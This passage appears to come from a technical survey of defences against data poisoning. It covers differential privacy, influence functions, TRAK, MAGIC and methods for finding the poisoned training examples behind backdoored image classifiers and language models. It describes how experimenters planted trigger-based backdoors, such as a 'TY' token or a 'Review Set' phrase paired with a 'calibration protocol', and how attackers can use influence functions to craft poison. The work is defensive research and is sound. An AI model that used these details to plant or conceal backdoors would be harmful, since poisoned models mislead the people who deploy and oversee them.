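Adding noise during training is an alternative to partitioning that limits how much any example can affect the model as a whole, rather than which parameters it can affect. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. This makes training differentially private, which means that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ.

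This also gives a certificate against poison that nobody has located. Suppose a developer trains many models in this way with ε = 0.1, and 10% of them give the wrong one of two possible answers. Each change to the data can multiply that share by at most e^0.1, ignoring δ. After 16 changes, the share is at most 10% × e^1.6, or 49.5%, so most of the models still give the right answer. The method again requires training many models.

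Differentially private training also meets the definition of certified deletion for a single record, with no further work when someone requests the deletion. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of records, because applying the inequality once for each of k records gives a factor of e^(kε). If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, and retraining without the poison gives a backdoored model 1% of the time, then with 10 poisoned examples the probability that the existing model is backdoored is at most about 2.7%. With 46 examples, which is fewer than most backdoor attacks use, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

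Better methods change the model first and use noise only to hide the remaining error. X cites Koloskova and colleagues (2025) for extending certified deletion to neural networks. Their method continues training on the remaining data with added noise until the noise hides which model the training started from. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but tends to make the model less accurate.

Guo and colleagues' method for linear models takes a single Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so deleting twice as many examples makes it about four times as large. Once the error is too large for the added noise to mask, the developer has to retrain. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, the noise lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 96.2%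 to 94.8%. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that for more complex models, the method needs features learned either from public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, or with differential privacy.

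## Influence functions: estimating what removal would do

Replaying a training run without a group of examples shows exactly what removing them would do, but each group requires another run. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this technique from statistics into modern machine learning.

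Influence functions give each training example a weight, where 1 means the example counts fully and 0 means it is absent. They measure how fast the model changes as an example's weight starts to fall from 1, then assume that the model keeps changing at that rate until the weight reaches 0.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ). Adding a small extra weight ε to one example z moves the minimum to new parameters θ_ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

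∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Let Δ = θ_ε − θ̂ be the change in the parameters. For small changes, ∇R(θ_ε) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the loss curves around θ̂. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. In the other gradient we can replace θ_ε by θ̂, which causes an error only of order ε². This leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so

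Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. To get from the parameters to a behaviour, such as the loss on a test input, we multiply by the gradient of that behaviour:

change in L(z_test) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If z_test is a triggered image with the attacker's label, a positive value means removing z would make the model less likely to give that label. Examples with large positive values are therefore suspect.

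The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and that training reaches that minimum. Regularised logistic regression satisfies these assumptions, but neural networks generally don't.

### What each factor does

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how much another gradient step on example z would change the parameters at the end of training. It is large for examples that the model gets wrong and close to zero for those it predicts confidently and correctly. The formula can therefore assign almost no influence to poisoned examples that the model has learned perfectly.

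The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. For a gradient of the same size, removing an example moves the parameters only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply and much further in directions where it is nearly flat.

The gradient ∇L(z_test, θ̂) translates the movement of the parameters into a change in the behaviour.

Koh and Liang tested these factors on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the factor for the training loss, they overestimated the influence of many images that the model already classified well. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them made this less likely.

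The full formula can work very well when a few unusual examples cause an error. In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed all but four of the young children from the training data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients.

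### Removing one of two examples

The two-example model from the discussion of PrIU shows how the formula can fail even when all its assumptions hold. One example has label 1 and weight 1, and the other has label 3 and weight q. The best parameter is their weighted average:

w(q) = (1 + 3q)/(1 + q), with derivative dw/dq = 2/(1 + q)²

At q = 1, the parameter is 2 and its derivative is 0.5. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the second example lowers the parameter by 0.5, to 1.5. Removing it lowers the parameter by 1, to the remaining label. The prediction is too small because the formula uses the derivative at q = 1 for the whole change from q = 1 to q = 0, while the derivative rises from 0.5 to 2 over that range.

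Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct this by using the curvature that remains after the example is gone. In the example, each squared error contributes a curvature of 1, so removing one reduces the total from 2 to 1. Dividing by 1 instead of 2 doubles the estimate from 0.5 to 1, which is exactly right. For logistic regression and similar models, the correction multiplies each influence by

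1/(1 − h)

where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that comes from the example itself. Here h is 1/2. In a large dataset with few parameters, h is close to zero and the correction hardly matters. It matters when there are about as many parameters as examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on logistic regression for images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates mostly stayed close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On images of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

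### Nine copies of the same poison

The effect of removing a group is harder to estimate than the effect of removing a single example. Suppose there is one clean example with label 1 and nine poisoned copies with label 3, so the average label is 2.8. The ordinary and rescaled methods both estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member.

| Removed | Influence function | Rescaled | Retraining |
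|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned copy | −0.02 | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| The clean example | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| All nine poisoned copies | −0.18 | −0.20 | −1.80 |

The rescaled estimate is exact for removing any one example, but wrong by a factor of nine for removing the group. Removing one copy has a small effect because the other eight keep the average near 3, but nothing keeps it there once all nine are removed.

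A Newton step for the whole group correctly predicts −1.8. It divides the group's total gradient by the curvature that remains without the group, which is 1 here. But this requires a new calculation for each group, whereas adding individual scores lets one find the group with the largest predicted effect by taking the highest-scoring examples.

The signs of the scores are still useful in this case. All nine poisoned copies have negative scores and the clean example has a positive one, so a search for examples that push the average up would find the poison. Ranking by absolute value would put the clean example first, since its score is nine times as large. If the model fits all the poison perfectly, the signs no longer help. In the two-example backdoor, where a cross term cancels the effect of removing either example, both gradients are zero at the end of training, so both influence scores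 are zero too.

### Why neural networks are harder

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

Three of them come from how people train neural networks and adapt the formula to them. First, a neural network's loss has many minima. The formula describes a small move from the current one, while retraining from scratch may end up at another. Second, the network's Hessian may not have a usable inverse, so researchers add a small constant λ to its diagonal. This damping works like a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, and retraining has no such penalty. Third, the derivation assumes that the gradient of the average loss is zero, but developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

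The remaining two parts are the errors from the linear approximation and from approximating the inverse Hessian. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, both were much smaller than the other three, so better approximations of the Hessian would have done little to bring the estimates closer to the results of retraining.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and actual changes rank the examples in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

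| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained network | Staying close to the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence estimates were essentially useless for predicting the result of retraining from scratch. They were much better at predicting the last column, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This is the result of raising the loss on the deleted example while keeping the parameters and all the predictions on the training data close to their original values. Bae and colleagues argue that predicting this is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. It is less reassuring for backdoors, because the predictions kept close to their original values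 include those on the other poisoned examples.

Koh and Liang had earlier found a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters. But they continued training from the existing parameters and considered only the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence, whereas Bae and colleagues deleted random examples.

Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, and that the gap between retraining from scratch and continued training also grew.

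### Cheap approximations of the curvature

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, so researchers avoid storing the full matrix. They can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and they use many such products to approximate multiplying a vector by the inverse Hessian.

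LiSSA divides by the curvature using a series of multiplications. For example, the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 1/0.5 = 2, and each term is the previous one times 1 − 0.5. LiSSA uses the same series for matrices, with the curvature estimated from small batches. The series converges slowly in directions where the curvature is small. If the curvature is 0.01, each term is 0.99 times the previous one, and it takes about 460 terms to bring the error below 1%. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps.

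EK-FAC is faster because it replaces the curvature of each layer with a product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It also ignores interactions between layers. Zhu and Cangelosi give a formula for its error, but they assume that its eigenvectors are correct and only its eigenvalues are wrong, so the formula doesn't cover the error from ignoring these interactions.

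### Asking about the wrong behaviour

Two methods can disagree even if both are exact, because they may measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence score has a clear meaning only after someone has specified three things:

- the behaviour, such as the loss on an input or the score of one class
- the intervention, such as removing an example or giving it slightly more weight
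- the training process that follows, such as a single gradient step or full retraining

They separate a mismatch between specifications from approximation error, which is the difference between an estimate and the exact value for the same specification.

To study this, they trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images of clothing. The loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the exact effects. They then changed one part of the specification at a time and used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of 1,000 training examples. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

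| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | loss and the score of one class | 0.408 |
| Intervention | removal and adding a weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | removal and adding a weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | one gradient step and five | 0.957 |
| Training process | one gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

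The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because each always rises when the other falls. The hard margin compares the correct class only with its strongest competitor, which changes the ranking. In the last row, a single gradient step and the response of a fully reoptimised model give almost unrelated rankings, although neither contains any error from a poor fit to a neural network.

When Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed, the ranking from the inverse Hessian became less accurate as the added weight grew, and the straight-line estimate for a gradient step became less accurate for larger steps, except when the behaviour was linear in the parameters, all as expected. They found broadly similar patterns for a small convolutional network, though its rankings for removal and added weight were nearly unrelated.

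A defender who wants to remove a backdoor needs to know how the attack success rate would change if a whole set of training examples were removed and the model were retrained from scratch. The standard influence function instead estimates how the loss on one input would change if one example's weight changed slightly and the existing parameters were adjusted slightly in response. The attack success rate also has no useful derivative, because it changes only when a prediction flips. The defender has to replace it with a smooth measure, such as the average loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label.

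A high score may also reflect a feature of the input other than the one the investigator has in mind. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2-type language models in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence containing either a certain grammatical construction or a certain fact from the training data, then trained a second model on the rest. For the test cases that only the original model got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact.

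Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of two language models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

One remedy is to rank examples by the difference between two influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues also did this, using each example's influence on a correct sentence and on an almost identical incorrect one. A defender could similarly compare each example's influence on an input with and without the trigger, so that examples that merely resemble the rest of the input get less credit.

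### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of the examples, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the behaviour f.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples. Call the prediction f̂.
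4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

For subsets S_1, …, S_m,

LDS = ρ([f̂(S_1), …, f̂(S_m)], [f(S_1), …, f(S_m)])

where ρ is the rank correlation. Researchers then average the result over many test inputs.

LDS is a much better test than whether a method's top examples look plausible. But it depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method can get a perfect score with predictions that are much too small. Suppose, in the example with nine poisoned copies, we leave out one of the ten examples at random. The influence function predicts −0.02 for a poisoned copy and +0.18 for the clean example, and retraining gives −0.022 and +0.20. The order is right, so LDS is 1. The same is true for subsets that leave out two, five or nine examples, as long as some of the sampled subsets include the clean example and some don't. Yet the influence function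 underestimates the effect of removing all the poison by a factor of ten.

### TRAK, unrolling and MAGIC

The main methods for neural networks differ in how they estimate the derivative of the trained model with respect to each training example's weight.

TRAK treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters near the end of training. It computes a gradient for each training example and each test input, then compresses these gradients with random projections to keep the remaining calculation small. It averages over several trained models to reduce the noise from training. Once it has the training gradients, each additional test input takes little computation.

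Unrolled methods follow the training steps instead of assuming that training reached a minimum, so they include an example's effect on later steps. Suppose we train the two-example model, with labels 1 and 3, for only two steps from 0, with a step size of 0.25. The parameter goes to 1, then to 1.5. We can find the derivative with respect to the weight of the second example by working backwards:

- In step 2, the example pulls the parameter up by 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.5.
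- In step 1, it pulls the parameter up by 0.25 × (3 − 0) = 0.75. Step 2 halves any change in its starting point, so 0.375 of this remains.

The total, 0.875, is the exact derivative, even though training is far from finished. It only approximates the effect of removal, because retraining without the example ends at 0.4375, which is 1.0625 lower than before.

For large networks, storing and differentiating every step takes a lot of memory and computation. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) therefore approximates the derivative by combining unrolling with the inverse-Hessian approach.

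MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, up to rounding, by going through the training run backwards. It uses the REPLAY algorithm, which saves some intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed. For T training steps, REPLAY holds only about log(T) states in memory at once.

Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the quantity that MAGIC predicts. The expected squared error of a prediction f̂ has two parts:

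E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

If the seed varies, no attribution method can remove the variance Var(f), because it doesn't come from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so this variance is zero. MAGIC then predicts how this particular model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data, which suits a defender who has one backdoored model to repair.

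With 1% of the data removed at random, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. It reached 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute size, so they avoid being correctly ordered but much too small. For random removals of this size, the best estimates are now very close to the results of retraining.

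The estimates became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. A linear approximation can't avoid this, no matter how exactly it calculates the slope.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and repeats this for each behaviour. For a single test image on CIFAR-10, it took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. MAGIC becomes slower than these methods when there are many test images. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the computation by using compressed derivatives to handle many queries together. Having to repeat the computation matters less for a known trigger, since the defender can average the loss over many triggered inputs and treat the average as one behaviour.

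A bigger limitation is that training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers may have to alter them before training starts. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps beforehand are often enough to make the rest of training smooth, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

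*MathaMAGICal* (2026) shows how sensitive this can be to one optimizer setting. The optimizer Adam divides by the square root of a running average, and adding a small constant under the root can make training smoother. For a model with 86 million parameters, a constant of 0.000001 gave an LDS of 0.96. With no constant, the scores were not finite numbers. With 0.0001, the model failed to learn the arithmetic it was being trained to do.

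### Error bounds

The existing error bounds mostly cover models with a convex loss, such as linear and logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins restate a 2019 bound on the distance between the influence estimate and the retrained parameters. The bound holds when the Hessian has an inverse that isn't too large and the removal changes the average gradient and curvature only a little. If those changes are at most δ, the error is at most a constant times δ².

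For linear regression on n random examples with d features, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that this bound applies to removals of up to about n/d² examples. With 50,000 examples, that is about five for 100 features and less than one for 1,000. Their theorem for rescaled influence functions applies to removals of up to about n/√d examples, or 5,000 with 100 features. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

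However, the theorem bounds only the gap between the rescaled estimate and a Newton step, not the gap to retraining. Another result from 2019 bounds the gap between that step and retraining for convex models, and in linear regression a Newton step matches retraining exactly.

The theorem also assumes that different examples mostly affect different directions in parameter space, but copies of the same poison affect the same directions. For the ten-example dataset, its conditions allow removing at most 4.5 examples, so it doesn't cover removing all nine copies. It covers removing four, but its bound on the gap is then about 1.25, while the actual gap is 0.04.

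For deep networks, the usual approximations have no such guarantees. MAGIC's derivative is exact, but Ilyas and Engstrom don't prove a bound on how far its prediction can be from the result of removing whole examples and retraining.

### Random subsets and chosen examples

A high LDS doesn't fill this gap, because LDS averages over random subsets and an attacker doesn't choose examples at random. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and any 50 of them are enough to sustain the backdoor. Removing a random 1% of the training images removes about five poisoned ones, and almost never more than 15, so the backdoor survives in virtually every model trained to calculate LDS. A method could give every poisoned image a score of zero, predict the small effects of the clean images perfectly, and get an LDS of 1. But it would wrongly predict that removing all 500 poisoned images changes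 nothing.

Attackers can use influence functions to design the poison. Koh and Liang calculated how to alter a training image to raise the loss on a chosen test image the most. They used a classifier for dogs and fish with 1,800 training images and retrained only its last layer. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, invisible changes to a single training image flipped the prediction. With ten altered training images, the attack worked on all but one.

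Rubinstein and Hopkins found that their method predicted the effect of removing a single mislabelled image better than ordinary influence functions did, but they don't expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning. A defender can still use influence scores to decide which groups to test first by replay.

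## Searching for the poisoned examples in a backdoored model

An influence score is supposed to predict the result of retraining, but a defender looking for poison only needs the poisoned examples to end up near the top of a list or together in one group. Researchers can test a search method by planting a backdoor, running the search, and counting how many of the poisoned examples it returns. In the most useful tests, they also delete the returned examples, retrain the model, and measure the attack success rate again.

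### Starting from one wrong answer

Poison Forensics (Shan et al.) starts from an input x_a that the model mislabeled as y_a. It splits the training data into two groups, discards the group that the attack didn't need, and repeats this on the remaining data until it can discard nothing more.

To judge a group G, the method compares the model's loss on the wrong answer with and without G in the training data. G counts as innocent if

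L(x_a, y_a) with all the data ≥ L(x_a, y_a) without G

because the model is then at least as confident in the attacker's label when G is missing. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned. Deleting 20,000 clean images raises the share of poison from 10% to about 17%, which should make the attack stronger if it changes anything.

A group can pass this test and still contain poison. If 200 of those 20,000 images were poisoned, deleting the whole group would still raise the share of poison in the remaining data to 16%, and the method would probably discard the 200 with the rest. High recall therefore depends on the split keeping poison out of the discarded groups. Shan and colleagues report that these groups contained only clean data in practice.

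The split uses a gradient for each training example, taken with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. Shan and colleagues replace the example's label with a "null" label that gives all K classes the same probability, so the gradient describes roughly how the weights would change if the model forgot the example. If h is the vector of features entering the last layer and p the vector of predicted probabilities, this gradient is

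(p − 1/K) hᵀ

If the gradient were computed with the example's own label y, it would be (p − y) hᵀ, which is almost zero once the model has learned the example. Ordinary influence functions have this problem, and the null label avoids it. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the gradients into two groups.

Retraining the model for every trial deletion would take too long. Shan and colleagues instead fine-tune it to predict the null label on the group being tested while keeping its predictions on everything else. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that fast deletion methods like this often fail to remove poison, but here the result only has to show whether the attack gets weaker.

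The tests used 1,000 misclassified inputs for each attack. The first four attacks in the table changed the labels of the poisoned images and used a poison rate of 10%. The malware attack did not change any labels.

| Trigger | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised patch | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
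| Real eyeglasses | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 programs | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These are very good results. An influence function's precision and recall stayed below 69% on the first attack, and its ImageNet run had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

Recall was lowest for the eyeglasses, where the search missed about two of roughly 76 poisoned photographs. The photographs it missed mostly contributed little to the attack. When Shan and colleagues repeated the attack without them, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of random poisoned photographs.

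They also tried four countermeasures an attacker might use against the search, and the most effective one lowered precision and recall by less than 4%. But the 10% poisoning rate is ten times that of several attacks described so far, and large groups of poisoned examples are probably easier to separate. The search also covers only the attack behind the observed mistake, so if someone else has planted a second backdoor in the same model, the search treats that backdoor's poisoned examples as clean.

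### The strongest feature in the data

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) search for poisoned examples without starting from a known wrong answer by the model. They train many models on random subsets of the training data. For each training example, they then fit a datamodel, a linear formula that predicts a model's output on that example from which examples were in its training subset. The coefficient w_ij estimates how much including example j in the training data helps the model give example i its label.

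Training on one poisoned example should help the model a lot with the others, because only poisoned examples link the trigger to the attacker's label. Suppose each of three poisoned stop signs has a coefficient of 0.3 for each of the other two. The six coefficients add up to 1.8. Three ordinary stop signs might have coefficients of only 0.02, adding up to 0.12, because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of other stop signs. The search looks for the group with the largest total.

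This search method has a theoretical guarantee, which is rare for such methods, but the guarantee assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Roughly, adding one example with the trigger must change the model's output on triggered examples more than adding one example with any natural feature changes the output on examples with that feature. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since a planted feature can otherwise look just like a natural one.

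The assumption can fail in at least two ways. A few dozen photographs of an unusual dog breed might reinforce each other as much as poisoned examples do, and the search could then return those photographs instead. An attacker could also add so many poisoned examples that they become redundant. If 50 poisoned images are enough and there are 500, a random half of the data contains about 250, and one more or less makes almost no difference. The coefficients between poisoned examples would then be close to zero. Smaller subsets would fix this, but the defender doesn't know how small they need to be, and every new subset size requires many more training runs.

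### Triggers that only the poisoned examples contain

For language models, some of the highest scores come from methods that compare a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token at its intermediate layers. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 examples of instructions and responses, put the token "TY" in front of 250 of the instructions, and changed the sentiment of the responses to those instructions to match the planted behaviour. They fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on this data. The trigger worked on more than 99% of test prompts, but never on models fine-tuned on clean data.

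Representation gradient tracing describes each example by two vectors. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which shows how that hidden state would have to change to make the response more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between a training example's vectors and those of the bad output.

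There were 250 poisoned examples, so the share of poisoned examples among the top 250 is both the precision and the recall. This share was between 99.7% and 99.9% for the new method and between 4% and 8% for the gradient-based methods, including influence functions. Picking examples at random would give 5%. In a related test that searched for harmful training examples, the new method took 22 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

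In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) found a similar gap on images. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by adding a small black-and-white grid, different for each class, to the corner of 50 images per class and changing their labels to the next class. For each triggered test image, they counted how many of the 50 relevant poisoned images were among a method's top 50. They considered only training images with a single label, so random picks found about 1% of the poisoned images.

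| Method | Recall in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 98.5% |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 5.8% |
| Random | 1.1% |
| Similarity of loss gradients | 1.0% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

The influence function was better at finding a single poisoned image than its recall suggests. It often ranked one at or near the top, but on average only three of its top 50 images were poisoned.

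Information loss, the new method, measures how much less certain a simplified statistical version of the model would be about its output if a set S of training examples were missing:

information loss of S = ½ ln(v without S / v with all the data)

where v is the variance of the model's output on the query. This can account for redundancy. Suppose nine identical poisoned copies are the only examples that provide information about the trigger, and that n copies leave a variance of 1/(1 + n). Removing one copy raises the variance from 1/10 to 1/9, which is an information loss of 0.05. Removing all nine raises it to 1, a loss of 1.15, more than twice the sum of the nine separate losses. Adding up individual influence scores would miss this. Searching all possible sets is infeasible, so Tailor and colleagues build the set one example at a time.

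*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) also reports a negative result for gradients. Its method saves a compressed gradient for every training example during training, which adds only 2.6% to the training time of a language model with a billion parameters. But in a search for a planted backdoor, similarity of hidden states beat every gradient-based score. This is weak evidence, because the run failed one of its own checks and the paper omits the figures. In a second test, an example's influence on itself identified mislabelled examples exactly as well as the size of its gradient did, because self-influence is the square of gradient size and so gives the same ranking.

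All of these backdoors have a trigger that appears only in poisoned examples, so a method that just finds the training examples most similar to the triggered input would get a nearly perfect score. Once a defender suspected that "TY" was the trigger, an ordinary text search would work too.

### Clean examples that contain the trigger

A harder test includes clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, the prompt named a "Review Set", a note stated that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the response ended with a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the same kind of note but named a "Practice Set" and had correct answers, so the trigger was the combination of "Review Set" and "calibration protocol". The fine-tuned model gave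 the attacker's answer to 80.9% of triggered questions and answered about 94% of the others correctly.

The researchers removed the 500 examples each method ranked highest, then retrained with the same seed. Precision and recall are again equal. They also tried different measures of the model's behaviour, such as the loss over the whole response or the model's raw score for the wrong answer alone. TracIn compares gradients at several checkpoints and adds up the results, while GradSim compares them only at the end of training.

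| Method | Behaviour measured | Recall and precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | score of the wrong answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn | lead of the wrong answer over the next best | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn | loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn | loss on the explanation | 11.3% | 79.5% |
| Similarity of hidden states | none | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| GradSim | score of the wrong answer | 22.3% | 79.5% |
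| TRAK | score of the wrong answer | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| Random | none | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Removing all the poison | none | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn, a gradient-based method, clearly performed best here. With the right measure, it found 84% of the poisoned examples, and deleting the examples it flagged worked about as well as deleting all of the poison. With the loss on the explanation, it did no better than chance. This makes sense because the poisoned examples kept their correct explanations and only the final answer was wrong.

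Searching by similarity of hidden states found about half of the poisoned examples. Of the examples it selected, 21% were clean ones containing the trigger phrase, about twice the share that random selection would include. Such examples made up 0.1% of the selections by the best version of TracIn. So similarity partly finds examples that look like the query, whether or not they caused the behaviour.

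Attack success, which averaged 56.8%, also varied widely across the three training runs. The spread is consistent with two runs that kept the backdoor at about 80% attack success and one that lost most of it.

The best method depended on the model. On Gemma-2-9B, TracIn's best version found 80% of the poison and hidden-state similarity found 24%. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor was weaker, similarity found 58% and TracIn 47%. A defender wouldn't know in advance which method to trust, but could try several and, for each one, retrain the model without the examples it flagged.

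The search also requires a triggered input and, for the gradient-based methods, the attacker's answer to it. The defender usually won't have these until somebody has used the backdoor. Li and colleagues repeated the search with untriggered questions, and with triggered questions paired with the correct answer. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking gets about 0.1. The best score of any gradient-based method fell from 0.87 to 0.31. Similarity of hidden states doesn't depend on the answer, so it scored 0.49 on triggered questions with either answer, but only 0.08 on untriggered ones.

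### Why hidden states often beat gradients

The last layer of a classifier shows one reason. The loss gradient of an example is (p − y) hᵀ, so the similarity between the gradients of examples i and j is a product of two factors:

[(p_i − y_i) · (p_j − y_j)] × [h_i · h_j]

The second factor is the similarity of the hidden states. If the network has learned to detect a trigger, this factor is large for any two triggered images, whatever else they show. The first factor depends on the model's remaining errors, so it is tiny for examples the model has learned well. A simple trigger is easy to learn, so the poisoned examples may be among the first to drop out of a gradient-based ranking.

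If a two-class model gives the attacker's label a probability of 99.9% on both the triggered test image and a poisoned training image, the first factor is 0.000002. For a difficult clean image with the same label, to which the model gives a probability of only 70%, the factor is 0.0006, which is 300 times as large. Even if the poisoned image's hidden state is ten times as similar to the test image's as the clean image's is, the clean image's score is 30 times as high.

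This would explain several of the results. Information loss uses gradients of the model's output instead of its loss, so they have no error factor. TracIn includes checkpoints from earlier in training, when the model probably still made mistakes on the poisoned examples. Poison Forensics uses the null label, which keeps the error large.

Gradient size can't be the full explanation, because some of the gradient methods that failed on the "TY" trigger use cosine similarity, which ignores size. A language model's gradient also combines the effects of all the tokens in a response, and most of these reflect the topic and wording more than the trigger. Representation gradient tracing uses only the point where the prompt ends and the response begins. Averaging over all tokens instead made it less accurate.

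### Subtler triggers

Similarity works only if the poisoned examples have something in common that shows up in the hidden states. In another test on the science questions, Li and colleagues gave 500 of the 5,000 examples a wrong answer and changed nothing else, so there was no trigger. The ranking by hidden states scored 0.10, no better than chance. Multiplying the similarities by terms for the errors on the training example and the query, much like the first factor above, raised the score to 0.98. These terms can hide a well-learned trigger because its errors vanish, but the model had seen this data only once and probably hadn't learned the wrong answers well enough for that to happen.

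Attackers can also avoid both wrong labels and obvious patches. In a clean-label backdoor, they alter only images that already belong to the target class and leave the labels as they are. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a similarity search on four such attacks. They assumed that an expert had already examined 22 images from CIFAR-10 and confirmed that two were poisoned and 20 were clean, two from each class. A separate network, trained on other images, provides the features. Each remaining training image then gets the score

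g = Σ_(poisoned j) e^(τ s_j) / Σ_(all j) e^(τ s_j)

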